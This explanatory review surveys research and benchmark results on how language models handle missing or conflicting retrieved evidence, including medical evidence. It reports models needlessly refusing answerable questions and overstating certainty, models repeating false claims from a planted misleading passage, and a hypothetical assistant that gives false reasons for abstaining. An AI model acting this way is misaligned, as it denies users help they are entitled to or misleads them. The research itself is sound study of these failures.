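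The difference was largest for conflicting opinions and research. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extra reasoning gave the right kind of answer to 36% of these questions. This rose to 73% when the prompt included the type the model had predicted, and to 88% when it included the correct type. The model could usually explain the disagreement when told to, so most of its failures came from not recognising that the question called for this.

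### Typing conflicts without a large model

Running a large model an extra time for every question adds cost and delay. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, tested 11 "decision models", which return a probability for each of a fixed set of options without writing any text. They used 406 of the CONFLICTS questions and gave every system the same pages:

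| System | Correct type | Cost per 1,000 questions | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 decision models | 50.0–67.0% | Up to $0.41 | 0.26–0.72 seconds |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.3% | $1.66 | 1.55 seconds |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70.0% | $3.65 | 2.18 seconds |

Always answering "no conflict" would have scored 35%. For eight of the 11 decision models, sending Gemini 3.8 Flash the quarter of questions they answered with the least confidence gave an accuracy statistically indistinguishable from using Gemini for every question, and cost 25% to 37% as much. With only 406 questions, the comparison could have missed a real loss of a few percentage points.

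Khatri and colleagues also tried replacing the five-way choice with simpler yes/no questions, such as whether all the answers could be correct. All 11 decision models did worse with these questions than with the five-way choice. One model answered yes to that example question almost as readily for contested topics as for complementary answers, so it labelled 89 of the 102 questions with conflicting opinions or research as complementary. An assistant that relied on such labels for packet B would present a disagreement as if the sources were compatible.

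Shuffling the pages also changed the predicted type for 5% to 42% of the questions, depending on the decision model, and for 9% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The decision models often missed a single false source. When the researchers altered one page in a set whose pages had agreed, the decision models labelled 7% to 67% of these sets as misinformation, compared with 52% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

It is also unclear how much these predictions improve the final answers. Khatri and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write answers and two other model runs judge them. The correct types raised the share of suitable answers by 7.4 percentage points according to the first judge and 5.7 according to the second. Types predicted by Gemini 2.5 Flash raised it by 3.7 points according to the first judge but made no significant difference according to the second. Types from 10 of the 11 decision models did about as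 well as Gemini's, but this is useful only if predicted types improve answers at all.

### Reading the model's internal activity

A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every piece of text. Researchers can train a linear probe to predict a label from this list without changing the language model. For each possible label, the probe multiplies the numbers by learned weights and adds up the results. It then picks the label with the highest total.

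Huq and colleagues, whose rule allows the outcomes answer, decline and report a conflict, trained a probe to predict which outcome is right. They took 2,391 questions from existing datasets and made three versions of each, for a total of 7,173 items. Every version has five documents:

| Right outcome | Documents |
|---|---|
| Answer | One that contains the answer, four that a keyword search found but that don't contain it |
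| Decline | Five that a keyword search found but that don't contain the answer |
| Report a conflict | One that contains the answer, a copy altered to give a different answer, three that don't contain either |

The researchers replaced real names with invented ones so that a model couldn't answer from memory. The probe reads the hidden state of the prompt's last token at one layer, usually near the middle of the model, so it produces a result before the model writes anything. Across 16 models, its accuracy on held-out questions ranged from 0.69 for a very small model to 0.91 for two Qwen3.5 models, compared with 0.33 for guessing.

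Huq and colleagues compared the probe with prompts that told the same models to refuse or report a conflict when appropriate. Many of the smaller models ignored the instructions and always answered. For the three models that followed them best, the table shows the share of items handled correctly, averaged over four prompts:

| Model | Answer: prompts / probe | Decline: prompts / probe | Report a conflict: prompts / probe |
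|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 66% / 69% | 94% / 93% | 58% / 84% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 41% / 86% | 97% / 93% | 44% / 90% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73% / 85% | 66% / 87% | 76% / 94% |

When prompted, gpt-oss-20b and OLMo nearly always recognised missing evidence but missed about half of the conflicts. This pattern is common, but Qwen3-4B did better on conflicts than on missing evidence.

The comparison favours the probe in some ways. It had trained on about 5,000 items built in the same way as the test items, while the prompted models had no such training. The scoring program also looked for set phrases, so a model that described a conflict in other words could lose credit. With its best single prompt, gpt-oss-20b reached an accuracy of 0.82, the same as its probe.

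The probe results support treating conflict as a separate state. Huq and colleagues also trained a version of the probe that only predicted whether to answer. Averaged over ten models, this version wrongly classified 12.7% of the cases with missing or conflicting evidence as answerable, compared with 10.4% for the three-way probe.

### Probing for the strength of clinical evidence

A probe might also detect how strong the evidence for a medical claim is. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) gave 22 openly available models short clinical claims without the studies behind them. Linear probes predicted each claim's evidence grade, from "high" to "very low". Their median score was 71.8 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is a perfect ranking.

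The models' own stated grades were much worse. Among the models that gave usable replies, the median accuracy was 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing among four grades. These replies barely correlated with the assigned grades (−0.03, compared with 0.34 for the probes). Giving the models eight worked examples made little difference.

A simple classifier that counted words and short letter sequences in the claims scored 78.9, better than any of the 22 probes. Adding the models' hidden states to it lowered its score. The probes were probably picking up the vocabulary of well-supported claims, so their scores are a poor measure of how well the models judge evidence and don't establish that the models recognise strong evidence but fail to report it.

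The probes were also slightly worse at naming the exact grade than a program that always answered "low" would have been. Their median accuracy was 47%, well above 25%, but "low" was the right grade for 49% of the test claims.

The way the claims were graded makes the models' failure less surprising. About 96% of the graded claims came from single trials, and the grade depended on how each trial's risk-of-bias score compared with the others in the collection. The best-scoring band got "moderate", the middle "low" and the bottom "very low". The claim alone doesn't reveal that score. The method also differs from GRADE, in which reviewers rate a whole body of evidence rather than one trial's rank. The study is good evidence that people shouldn't rely on a grade that one of these models gives from the claim alone, but it doesn't show how well the models would grade studies they could read.

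### What a linear probe can and cannot show

A successful probe shows that a model's hidden states contain information from which a weighted sum can predict a label. The information might be about the evidence or about something that merely accompanies it, such as vocabulary, and the model might not use it when writing. Both studies ran checks to narrow this down:

| Check | Probe for evidence state | Probe for clinical grade |
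|---|---|---|
| Train on shuffled labels | Falls to chance | Falls to about chance |
| Use a word-count classifier instead | Near chance (36% correct) | Better than the probe |
| Test on different data | Works partly, with conflict untested | Near chance under a grading system left out of training |
| Change the hidden state | Often changes the generated text | No clearer effect on stated certainty than a random change |

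The evidence-state probe does better, but the word-count check is less reassuring for conflict than it looks, because every conflict item contains a document and an altered copy of it. A probe could learn to detect two nearly identical texts that differ in one name, a pattern that a classifier pooling the words of all five documents would easily miss. A pair of near-identical documents that agree would be a useful control, but Huq and colleagues report no such test.

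Translating the documents of 60 items into another language and back changed their wording, but two probes still scored 0.83 and 0.80, so these probes don't depend on exact phrasing. However, the story and its order stayed the same in the two translated documents. The five trials in packet B would be much harder to compare because they would come from different research teams, with their own methods, measurements and ways of reporting.

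Huq and colleagues tested whether the hidden state affects what a model writes by swapping it between items with different correct outcomes. Between 63% and 83% of the resulting texts differed substantially from the originals. But the inserted state also contains other information about the question it came from, so the change in text may not be due to the evidence state.

Results are mixed on more natural documents. Huq and colleagues tested four probes on RAGTruth, a set of real retrieval examples, without retraining them. Accuracy was between 0.84 and 0.92, but a score that weights each class equally was only 0.63 to 0.65. This gap typically means a probe does well on the common class and poorly on the rare one. RAGTruth also has no label for conflicting documents, so this test can't show whether the probes would detect real disagreements.

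A probe's accuracy also depends on the number of documents. For Llama-3.2-3B, the accuracy of a probe trained on sets of five documents fell from 0.84 to 0.68 when there were 20, while for Qwen3-4B it fell only from 0.86 to 0.81. Putting the question before the documents instead of after them also reduced accuracy. A developer would need to train and test a probe on prompts like those the assistant will use.

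A person can check labels for individual documents, which matters when someone may act on the advice. If the system reports that the fourth trial contradicts a claim, the person can read that trial. A probe gives one result for the whole set and doesn't identify which documents disagree. It also requires access to the model's hidden states and usually has to be trained separately for each model.

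A probe adds almost no delay, while checking documents one by one took Claude Haiku 4.5 about ten seconds per item in the ConflictScore test. A developer could use a probe to decide which answers need the slower check, but any conflict the probe missed would go unchecked. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Huq and colleagues tested that combination.

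## How models behave when documents are missing or conflicting

A model that can detect a gap or a contradiction in its documents may still answer as if neither existed. To test this, researchers take questions with known answers, remove the documents that contain the answer or add ones that dispute it, and record the model's response. Most of these tests use general-knowledge questions. Results vary widely, partly because the tests differ in how they create the gap and in what they count as a correct response.

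### The first tests: answer or abstain

Earlier work on retrieval mostly measured whether documents were relevant. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, asked whether they contained enough information for a definite answer. In one of their examples, the question is which country Ali lives in, and according to the document he lives in Paris. This is relevant but insufficient, because there is a Paris in France and another in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the document sufficient. Joren and colleagues also classed contradictory documents as insufficient, so their results don't separate packet A from packet B.

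They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to sort sets of documents into sufficient and insufficient, after it had matched human labels in 93% of 115 difficult cases. They then compared how often three leading models of 2024 abstained with and without documents:

| Model | Abstained without documents | Abstained with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

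Some of this drop is desirable, because the documents did answer some of the questions. But when the documents were insufficient, all the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

The models also answered correctly in 35% to 62% of the cases where the documents were insufficient. Some of these answers came from training, and others were guesses, which are easy to get right on yes/no questions. Sometimes the documents supplied one part of the answer and the model's training supplied the rest. A system that abstained whenever its documents were insufficient would lose all these correct answers.

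*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. One question is how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, with no weight given for the dog. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. The six kinds of question include those with false premises and those with missing details, but not those where documents disagree.

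The best-known result is that models trained to reason step by step abstain less often. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary models they were based on. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. They were worse at abstaining even on mathematics questions with essential information removed, although this training had made them better at solving complete problems. Their reasoning often included doubts that their final answers left out. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding models for correct answers teaches them to give a definite answer every time.

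The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of openly available models, so it doesn't establish that all reasoning training has this effect. A system prompt describing when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often when they should, with little increase in needless abstention.

### Refusing for the wrong reason

A model can correctly refuse to answer but give the wrong reason. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested separately whether models refused when they should and whether they identified the right reason. They took questions that leading models could answer and altered the question or its documents to introduce one of six flaws. A contradictory document might give a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million, while a document with missing information might leave out the name of the chief executive the question asks about.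 The more than 30 models tested had to either answer or choose a refusal code for the flaw. Some changes were mild enough that the model should still have answered.

With a single passage, the best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, refused with the right code in 73.0% of the cases that called for refusal. With several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, at 47.4%. Letting Claude 4 Sonnet reason for longer raised its single-passage score by less than one percentage point.

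Evaluating a model's refusals takes more than one measure. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the single-passage cases that called for refusal, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered, and it chose the right reason only 54.1% of the time.

When models were unsure of the reason, they tended to choose "missing information". This code made up 25% of all their responses in the single-passage test, although only about one in six of the altered items were missing information. They most often misused it for ambiguous questions and for documents with the wrong level of detail, such as two people's salaries when the question asks for a city's average income. An assistant that did the same would tend to describe any problem with its evidence as a lack of evidence.

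### When the documents almost answer the question

Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, studied documents that are on topic but lack a needed fact. They told 12 openly available models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents didn't contain the answer, then gave them 300 questions with sufficient evidence and 300 without. All 12 often answered anyway. These seven cover the full range:

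| Model | Answered despite insufficient evidence | Refused despite sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 99.3% | 0.3% |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 82.7% | 3.0% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 68.0% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.3% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.7% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 27.0% |
| Phi-4 | 40.0% | 18.3% |

Both columns matter because Qwen3-14B looks more careful than the larger Qwen3-32B but refused more than twice as many questions that it could have answered from the documents.

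Chen and colleagues warn that a badly built test can reveal which documents are insufficient. In their example, the question is when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. One passage names the director, and another gives his year of birth. There are three ways to make this evidence insufficient, and each can leave a clue:

| Change | Possible clue |
|---|---|
| Delete the passage with the birth year | There are fewer passages |
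| Replace it with a passage about the film's awards | The new passage shares fewer words with the question |
| Keep both passages but ask where the director was born | The wording of the question differs |

Chen and colleagues measured how often a simple program could use such clues to pick the sufficient member of a pair, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. On one existing dataset, counting the passages gave the right answer 89.1% of the time. On another, counting the words that the question shared with the passage was right 99.3% of the time when the unanswerable questions were about something unrelated, but only 57.3% of the time when people had written them to fit the passage. A high score on the unrelated questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can recognise packet A, whose pages are all about supplement X.

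Some clues are hard to remove. On a third dataset, a program that measured how well the passages covered the question's important words was right 94.1% of the time. Adding the same 20 passages to both members of each pair cut its accuracy to 51.0%, but a classifier that read only the passages was still right 74.3% of the time.

Chen and colleagues also built RINSE, a program that judges whether evidence is sufficient before a model answers. It adds up three scores: how well the passages cover each part of the question, whether any passage contains a likely answer, and whether a small language model's hidden state suggests that the passages are sufficient when read together. On average across six datasets, RINSE ranked the sufficient evidence higher in 83.7% of pairs, compared with 78.4% for GPT-6 Luna, a frontier model from 2026. This comparison favours RINSE, because GPT-6 Luna could output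 only "yes" or "no". It gave the same reply for both members of 26% to 57% of pairs, depending on the dataset, and each tie counted as half a success.

When RINSE decided which questions to pass on to the 12 models, the share of cases they answered fell from 63.6% to 51.1% for insufficient cases and from 86.1% to 78.3% for sufficient ones. RINSE has no separate score for conflict, so it would probably rate the five trials in packet B as sufficient, since they all address cramps and report a result.

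### One false passage is not a visible conflict

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) introduced GRAB-RAG, a benchmark that asks models the same questions with different documents. In the "missing" condition, a model gets five passages that a search ranked highly but that don't contain the answer. In the "misleading" condition, it gets four such passages and one with a wrong answer in place of the right one. For example, for a question about who sang a song, a program changed the singer's name from Tami Lynn to Anne Archer throughout a passage about her.

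Setiawan told three small models to abstain if the documents didn't contain enough information. The table shows how often they answered anyway on two sets of questions, Natural Questions (NQ) and HotpotQA, which requires combining facts:

| Model | Missing: NQ / HotpotQA | Misleading: NQ / HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 1.0% / 0.0% | 43.1% / 13.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% / 0.9% | 74.3% / 27.9% |
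| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% / 0.0% | 71.3% / 19.4% |

The low rates in the "missing" column seem to contradict the results of Chen and colleagues, whose models answered at least 40% of the questions with insufficient evidence. The models and prompts differ, but much of the difference in results is probably due to how the researchers created the gaps. Setiawan removed every passage that held the answer, whereas Chen and colleagues often left in part of the necessary evidence or asked a question that the passage almost answered. A small model may therefore abstain reliably when its documents contain nothing close to an answer, but fail to abstain when they contain most of one.

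The misleading condition doesn't test how models handle conflicting sources. If someone altered one page in packet A to say that a trial of X had found relief from cramps, the other four pages still wouldn't mention cramps, so nothing in the packet would dispute the claim. A careful reader can find the disagreement in packet B by comparing the trials, but would need outside knowledge or another search to find the error in the altered packet A.

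Setiawan acknowledges this distinction but still counts every answer in the misleading condition as a failure, including correct ones. That standard is demanding because the models could answer only 12.0% of these questions correctly without documents, so they would rarely have known that the passage was wrong. Under Joren and colleagues' definition, the same passages would be sufficient, because sufficient documents can support a wrong answer.

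The results show that models can easily repeat a false claim from one passage to the user. With the instruction to abstain, 63% of the models' answers in this condition repeated the false name or figure, and only 3% were correct. Asking the models to reason first about whether the evidence was sufficient lowered the average answer rate only from 41.6% to 37.8%. This makes sense because the false passage appears sufficient.

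Setiawan also compared each model's answer with the one it gave without documents, and made the system abstain if a confident answer from memory disagreed. This cut the answer rate for misleading documents to 13.3%, but it also cut the rate when all five passages were good, from 79.3% to 33.4%. Another version checked whether the passages contradicted the remembered answer. It answered 54.7% of the questions with good passages and 14.0% of those with a misleading one, but it could not catch an error that the passage and the model's memory shared.

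### Contradictions in full view

Models can also fail to report contradictions when they see all of the conflicting statements. Kurfali and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, placed three mutually exclusive statements in long documents and varied their position, repetition and layout. They found that models almost always picked one of the three and gave no sign of uncertainty. This fits the results from the CONFLICTS benchmark, where models described disagreements much more often when told in the prompt that the sources disagreed.

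A contradiction can also make a model give a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise get right. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) combines text with facts from a knowledge graph, a database that records how people, places and things are related. Qwen3-8B scored 86.0 out of 100 when the evidence was consistent. Its score fell to 21.9 with one type of conflict but only to 76.2 with another, so an average over all conflicts would hide a large difference. The scores measure whether the model gives the reference answer, not whether it mentions the conflict.

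### EviBench: missing and conflicting evidence together

Real evidence can be both incomplete and contradictory. *EviBench* (Shan, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) combines the two problems in 3,182 Chinese-language questions about products sold on live video. The evidence includes images, video frames, speech and text. The researchers removed some of these sources, or edited the product text to contradict another source. In one case, a size chart gives a measurement of 52 centimetres and the edited text gives 55.

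Each model chooses one of four responses, labels the evidence state, cites its sources and decides whether to abstain. The five conditions in the test correspond to four labels:

| Condition | Questions | Right label | Abstain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and consistent | 794 | Supported | No |
| A source is missing, but the rest are enough | 1,720 | Missing | No |
| A source is missing, and the rest are not enough | 242 | Insufficient | Yes |
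| Sources conflict | 56 | Conflict | Yes |
| A source is missing, and the others conflict | 370 | Conflict | Yes |

"Insufficient" is the closest match to silence. "Missing" means only that one channel, such as the video, is absent; the remaining sources may still settle the question.

Shan and colleagues tested ten models without training them for the task. The table includes the six commercial models and the open model that most often chose the right response:

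| Model | Right response | Right label | Conflict detection (F1) | Abstained when it should | Abstained when it should not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.8% | 38.5% | 96.9 | 97.0% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.1% | 76.6% | 94.5 | 96.6% | 20.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.6% | 44.4% | 93.0 | 91.0% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.1% | 62.4% | 96.6 | 96.1% | 20.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.3% | 59.4% | 95.1 | 93.3% | 22.3% |
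| GPT-5.2 | 78.3% | 31.5% | 77.5 | 74.6% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 76.1% | 26.4% | 14.7 | 22.6% | 27.2% |

The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed conflicts and false reports of one.

Shan and colleagues emphasise the gap between GPT-5.5's 86.8% for the right response and its 38.5% for the right label. But most of its labelling errors can't come from confusing missing evidence with conflicting evidence. GPT-5.5 mislabelled about 1,957 questions, and the right response was to abstain on only 668 questions in the test, so at least 1,289 of the errors were on questions with enough evidence to answer. A model that labelled every question with enough evidence "supported", and made no other mistakes, would get only 46% of the labels right.

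GPT-5.5 did well on the distinction that matters for packets A and B. Its scores imply that it failed to abstain on about 20 of the 668 questions, and that it was wrong about whether there was a conflict at most 27 times in the whole test. It can therefore rarely have confused insufficient evidence with conflicting evidence. It was more often too cautious, abstaining on about one in six answerable questions. Qwen3-Omni-30B missed most of the conflicts and usually answered when it should have abstained.

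The four open models did worse when evidence was both missing and conflicting than when it was only conflicting, choosing the right response in only 6% to 19% of cases with both problems. The commercial models for which Shan and colleagues report this breakdown also did worse. The comparison is rough because only 56 questions have a conflict and no missing source.

These results are encouraging for frontier models, but the contradictions were artificial and often as obvious as two different measurements, unlike the disagreement in packet B. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the questions and reference answers, which may have favoured those two models, although people checked every item and left 93.7% unchanged.

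### What each test counts as correct

A score for "handling bad evidence" can mean quite different things:

| Test | Right response to insufficient evidence | Right response to conflicting sources | Strongest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joren and colleagues | Abstain, or answer correctly anyway | The same, because conflict counts as insufficient | Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
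| Kirichenko and colleagues | Abstain or express uncertainty in any form | No such category | GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Muhamed and colleagues | Refuse with the code for missing information | Refuse with the code for contradiction | Claude 4 Opus, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 |
| Chen and colleagues | Reply "unanswerable" | Not tested | Open models of up to 32 billion parameters |
| Setiawan | Abstain | Not tested | Open models of up to 8 billion parameters |
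| Shan and colleagues | Abstain and choose "insufficient" | Abstain, choose "conflict" and name the two sources | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro |

Suppose a test contains 50 questions with silent pages, like packet A, and 50 with split trials, like packet B. It counts any abstention as correct. Three assistants never give a definite answer, but their reasons differ:

| Reason given for silent pages | Reason given for split trials | Score for abstaining | Score for the right reason |
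|---|---|---|---|
| "No page deals with cramps" | "The trials disagree" | 100% | 100% |
| "No page deals with cramps" | "No page deals with cramps" | 100% | 50% |
| "The trials disagree" | "No page deals with cramps" | 100% | 0% |

The third assistant gets a perfect score for abstaining, but every reason it gives is false. It invents trials for one group of users and omits real ones for the other. A developer who looked only at the abstention score would have no reason to prefer the first assistant, and training a model on that score would not discourage it from giving false reasons.

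*EnterpriseRAG* (2026) usefully tests knowledge gaps and factual conflicts as separate scenarios. But one of its measures, faithfulness, is the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved documents support. As with FActScore, a one-sided answer about packet B could therefore get a perfect score.

*Consensus or Conflict?* (2025) uses a stricter rule for questions with several possible answers. A model extracts the answers from a response and identifies which pairs conflict. The benchmark then measures the share of real conflicts that the response includes and the share of its included conflicts that are real. A response to packet B would have to give both findings to get full credit, and a response to packet A would lose credit for inventing a dispute between trials.

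Even a correct reason for refusing may not be enough for the person asking. If two assistants return the refusal code for "contradiction", they get the same score, even if one could describe all five trials in packet B and the other noticed only that two sentences clash. Kirichenko and colleagues would count a reply such as "three trials found relief and two did not" as an abstention, because their definition includes caveats and partial answers, but a test that requires an exact match with one reference answer would mark it wrong.

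The tests that score reasons also list the possible reasons in the prompt, which reminds the model to consider each one. Zhang and colleagues, who test models on medical abstracts, ask for the evidence state separately from the answer so that the wording of the answering task can't give the state away. In ordinary use, people ask only whether X helps with cramps, and the assistant has to notice and mention any problem with its evidence without being asked. The high scores of GPT-5.5 and the other commercial models in EviBench don't show how often these models would do that.

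## How models judge medical studies

Medical trials disagree in less obvious ways than the product listings in EviBench. The trials differ in size, quality and patients, and a reader has to decide how much weight to give each one. Cochrane's reviewers have already made these judgements for thousands of treatments, so researchers can give a model the same studies and compare its conclusion with the reviewers'.

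### MedEvidence: the same studies as the experts

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, introduced MedEvidence, a set of 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment than with another. The model sees the abstracts or full texts of the relevant studies and picks one of five answers:

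| Answer | What the reviewers had reported | Closest packet |
|---|---|---|
| Higher, or lower | A difference, stated plainly or with a hedge such as "may reduce" | B, if the pooled trials favour one side |
| No difference | "No difference" or "no significant difference" | C |
| Uncertain effect | An analysis too uncertain to support a conclusion | B, if the pooled trials settle nothing |
| Insufficient data | No study with enough data on this treatment, comparison and outcome | A |

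Of the 24 models tested, DeepSeek V3 did best, with 62.4% of answers correct, followed by GPT-4.1 with 60.4%. Extra reasoning did not reliably help, and medical fine-tuning usually lowered accuracy. All 24 models got the same 53 questions wrong.

The models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower", and slightly worse on "no difference" and "insufficient data". Every model did poorly on "uncertain effect". Even the better models rarely chose it, and they often confused it with "no difference".

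One question is whether infection rates differ between daily testing and ten days of isolation for school contacts of people with Covid-19. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference" because the only study found nearly equal rates of infection with symptoms. The reviewers had called the effect uncertain. Many test results for staff were missing, and the confidence interval was wide. The question also covered infections without symptoms, which DeepSeek V3 did not account for. It had the full article, so it could have found these problems.

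Some of the confusion may come from the labels. Polzak and colleagues counted "no significant difference" as "no difference", although a non-significant result can also come from trials too small to detect an effect. In another question that all the models got wrong, one study of drainage after surgery suggested less fluid build-up and a second found no significant difference. DeepSeek V3 called the effect uncertain, but the answer marked correct was "no difference", because the reviewers had pooled the studies and found no significant difference. If the pooled confidence interval was wide, "uncertain" was the better answer. Tayebi Arasteh instead labelled null trial results "uncertain" when building a collection of clinical claims.

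### When the studies disagree with the review

Polzak and colleagues also measured how accuracy changes as fewer of the studies agree with the review. They had DeepSeek V3 answer each question from one study at a time, and counted a study as agreeing if the model's answer matched the reviewers'. When given all the studies together, DeepSeek V3 was right on 92.45% of the questions where every study agreed and 41.21% of those where none did. They conclude that models, unlike experts, are not sceptical enough of what studies report.

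This comparison is partly circular, because DeepSeek V3 supplied both the agreement labels and the answers. If it misread a study when labelling it, the study counted as disagreeing, and the model was likely to misread it again when answering. For a question with only one study, labelling and answering are nearly the same task. So the drop from 92% to 41% reflects ordinary reading errors as well as a lack of scepticism, and probably overstates the effect of disagreement.

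Models were also more accurate when the reviewers had graded the evidence as more certain. No model assigned those grades, so this result avoids the circularity. But most questions with the answer "uncertain effect" have low grades, so the result may partly reflect the models' weakness on that answer.

Telling the models to weigh the evidence did not fix the problem. A second version of the test used a prompt with instructions to act as a Cochrane reviewer, summarise every study's design and population, and grade each study using a table of evidence levels. DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20%, and accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence. The table ranks studies mainly by design, so it gives little help in choosing between several randomised trials.

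MedEvidence doesn't test what a model would conclude from a search that found no trials, the clearest case of missing evidence, because Polzak and colleagues excluded empty reviews. For "insufficient data" questions, they supplied near-miss evidence: studies of the same treatments that measured another outcome, or studies that used another comparison. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, later reused 203 of the questions to test models on false trial reports, and dropped both "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data".

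### What newer models score

Later tests use different questions and scoring, so their results aren't directly comparable with the 62.4%. In Wang and Chen's *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025), GPT-5 beat the much weaker GPT-4o-mini by only 2% to 6% on questions about systematic reviews. Both models were weaker at spotting discrepancies and classifying the quality of evidence. GPT-5's accuracy was 59.1% for the least-cited reviews and 79.1% for the most-cited, which suggests that it relied partly on memorizing well-known findings.

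In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) made the task harder by having AI systems find the studies themselves. The systems searched the web and wrote a one-paragraph answer to each of 268 questions from recent Cochrane reviews. A language model then split each answer into single facts and compared them with the review. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the facts are correct and cover the reviewers' conclusions.

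Jung and colleagues filtered out Cochrane reviews and anything published after the review in question to stop the systems from copying the answer. The best system in the main test, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 0.337 with this filter and 0.508 without it. A newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, later scored 0.411 with the filter. The reviewers' own conclusions scored about 0.95 when Jung and colleagues submitted them as answers, so the scoring doesn't explain the gap. In 18 of the 20 logs they read closely, the system went wrong when combining evidence, for example by overstating findings that were "very uncertain".

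Between 44.8% and 84.0% of the paragraphs in the main test contained at least one fact that contradicted the review. The figure was 50.8% for OpenEvidence, a service for doctors, and 56.3% for Google's AI Overviews, even though both consumer services could access the review.

These percentages are sensitive to small scoring errors because a single contradicted fact counts against the whole paragraph. If the judging model wrongly marks 3% of facts as contradicted, 46% of error-free 20-fact paragraphs would appear to contain a contradiction. Some error is likely, since two medical experts agreed on only 69% of labels for whether a review supported, contradicted or did not support a fact. The low F1 scores are better evidence that the systems fall well short of the reviewers.

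### EvidenceAgentBench: the right grade with the wrong wording

*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) tested four openly available models on 65 questions from 50 Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. The models searched medical databases and wrote structured answers, which another model scored for the direction and size of the effect, the GRADE certainty, wording that matched that certainty, harms and citations. Average scores ranged from 0.839 to 0.895 out of 1 when the models could find the review, but fell to between 0.320 and 0.570 when Gumus hid it and blocked anything newer than the reviewers' search.

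Part of that fall came from models that kept searching until they ran out of turns. They submitted no answer in 43 of 160 attempts, and doubling the number of turns raised two models' scores by about 0.29 on the most affected questions. The models also could not always reconstruct the data that the hidden reviews had pooled. Neither problem is much evidence of how well a model weighs the studies it has read.

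With the review available, the most common fault was in the wording. GRADE has standard phrases for each level of certainty, and the models often dropped them:

| Certainty in the review | Wording it calls for | Answers without that wording |
|---|---|---|
| High | A plain statement | 10% |
| Moderate | "Probably" or "likely" | 29% |
| Low | "May" or "might" | 48% |
| Very low | "Very uncertain" | 5% |

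Of the answers with overly strong wording, 92% named an acceptable certainty level elsewhere. For example, a model could report that the evidence was of low certainty and still write that the treatment "makes little or no difference". Models that had read the review used overly strong wording in 18% of their answers.

Many of the overstated answers concerned null results. Gumus leaves physicians to decide whether a plain "little or no difference" should lose a point. There is a good case that it should when certainty is low, because the phrase makes an inconclusive finding sound like the evidence in packet C. Someone who reads only the first sentence would give up on a treatment that might work.

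The scores are provisional because physicians had not yet checked the scoring rules or any of the answers. Gumus tested no frontier models. Only one question came from a review that had found no evidence, so the results help show whether models overstate certainty but not how they handle an absence of evidence.

### Four evidence states and three tasks

*Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, from November 2026, covers both absent and conflicting evidence in one test. Zhang and colleagues looked for likely disagreements by searching a database of biomedical relationships for pairs, such as a drug and a gene, with both positive and negative reported links. They collected two to four abstracts for each pair, and an AI system labelled the state of the evidence and proposed an answer. Two reviewers checked 5,000 of these items, and a final automatic filter left 3,602 questions.

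Zhang and colleagues gave eight models three separate tasks:

1. Name the evidence state from the question and abstracts.
2. Answer in the way the state calls for, with claims that the abstracts support and no self-contradiction.
3. Reach the same main conclusion as the reference answer.

The table shows how often the eight models named the state correctly, on average. "Compatible" means that the findings agree or complement each other. An unresolved conflict is one that the abstracts don't explain.

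| Evidence state | Questions | Named correctly | Most common way of understating the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible | 1,440 | 80.5% | – |
| Apparent conflict | 901 | 47.8% | Called compatible (29.7%) |
| Unresolved conflict | 780 | 50.6% | Called apparent (34.9%) |
| Insufficient evidence | 481 | 76.7% | – |

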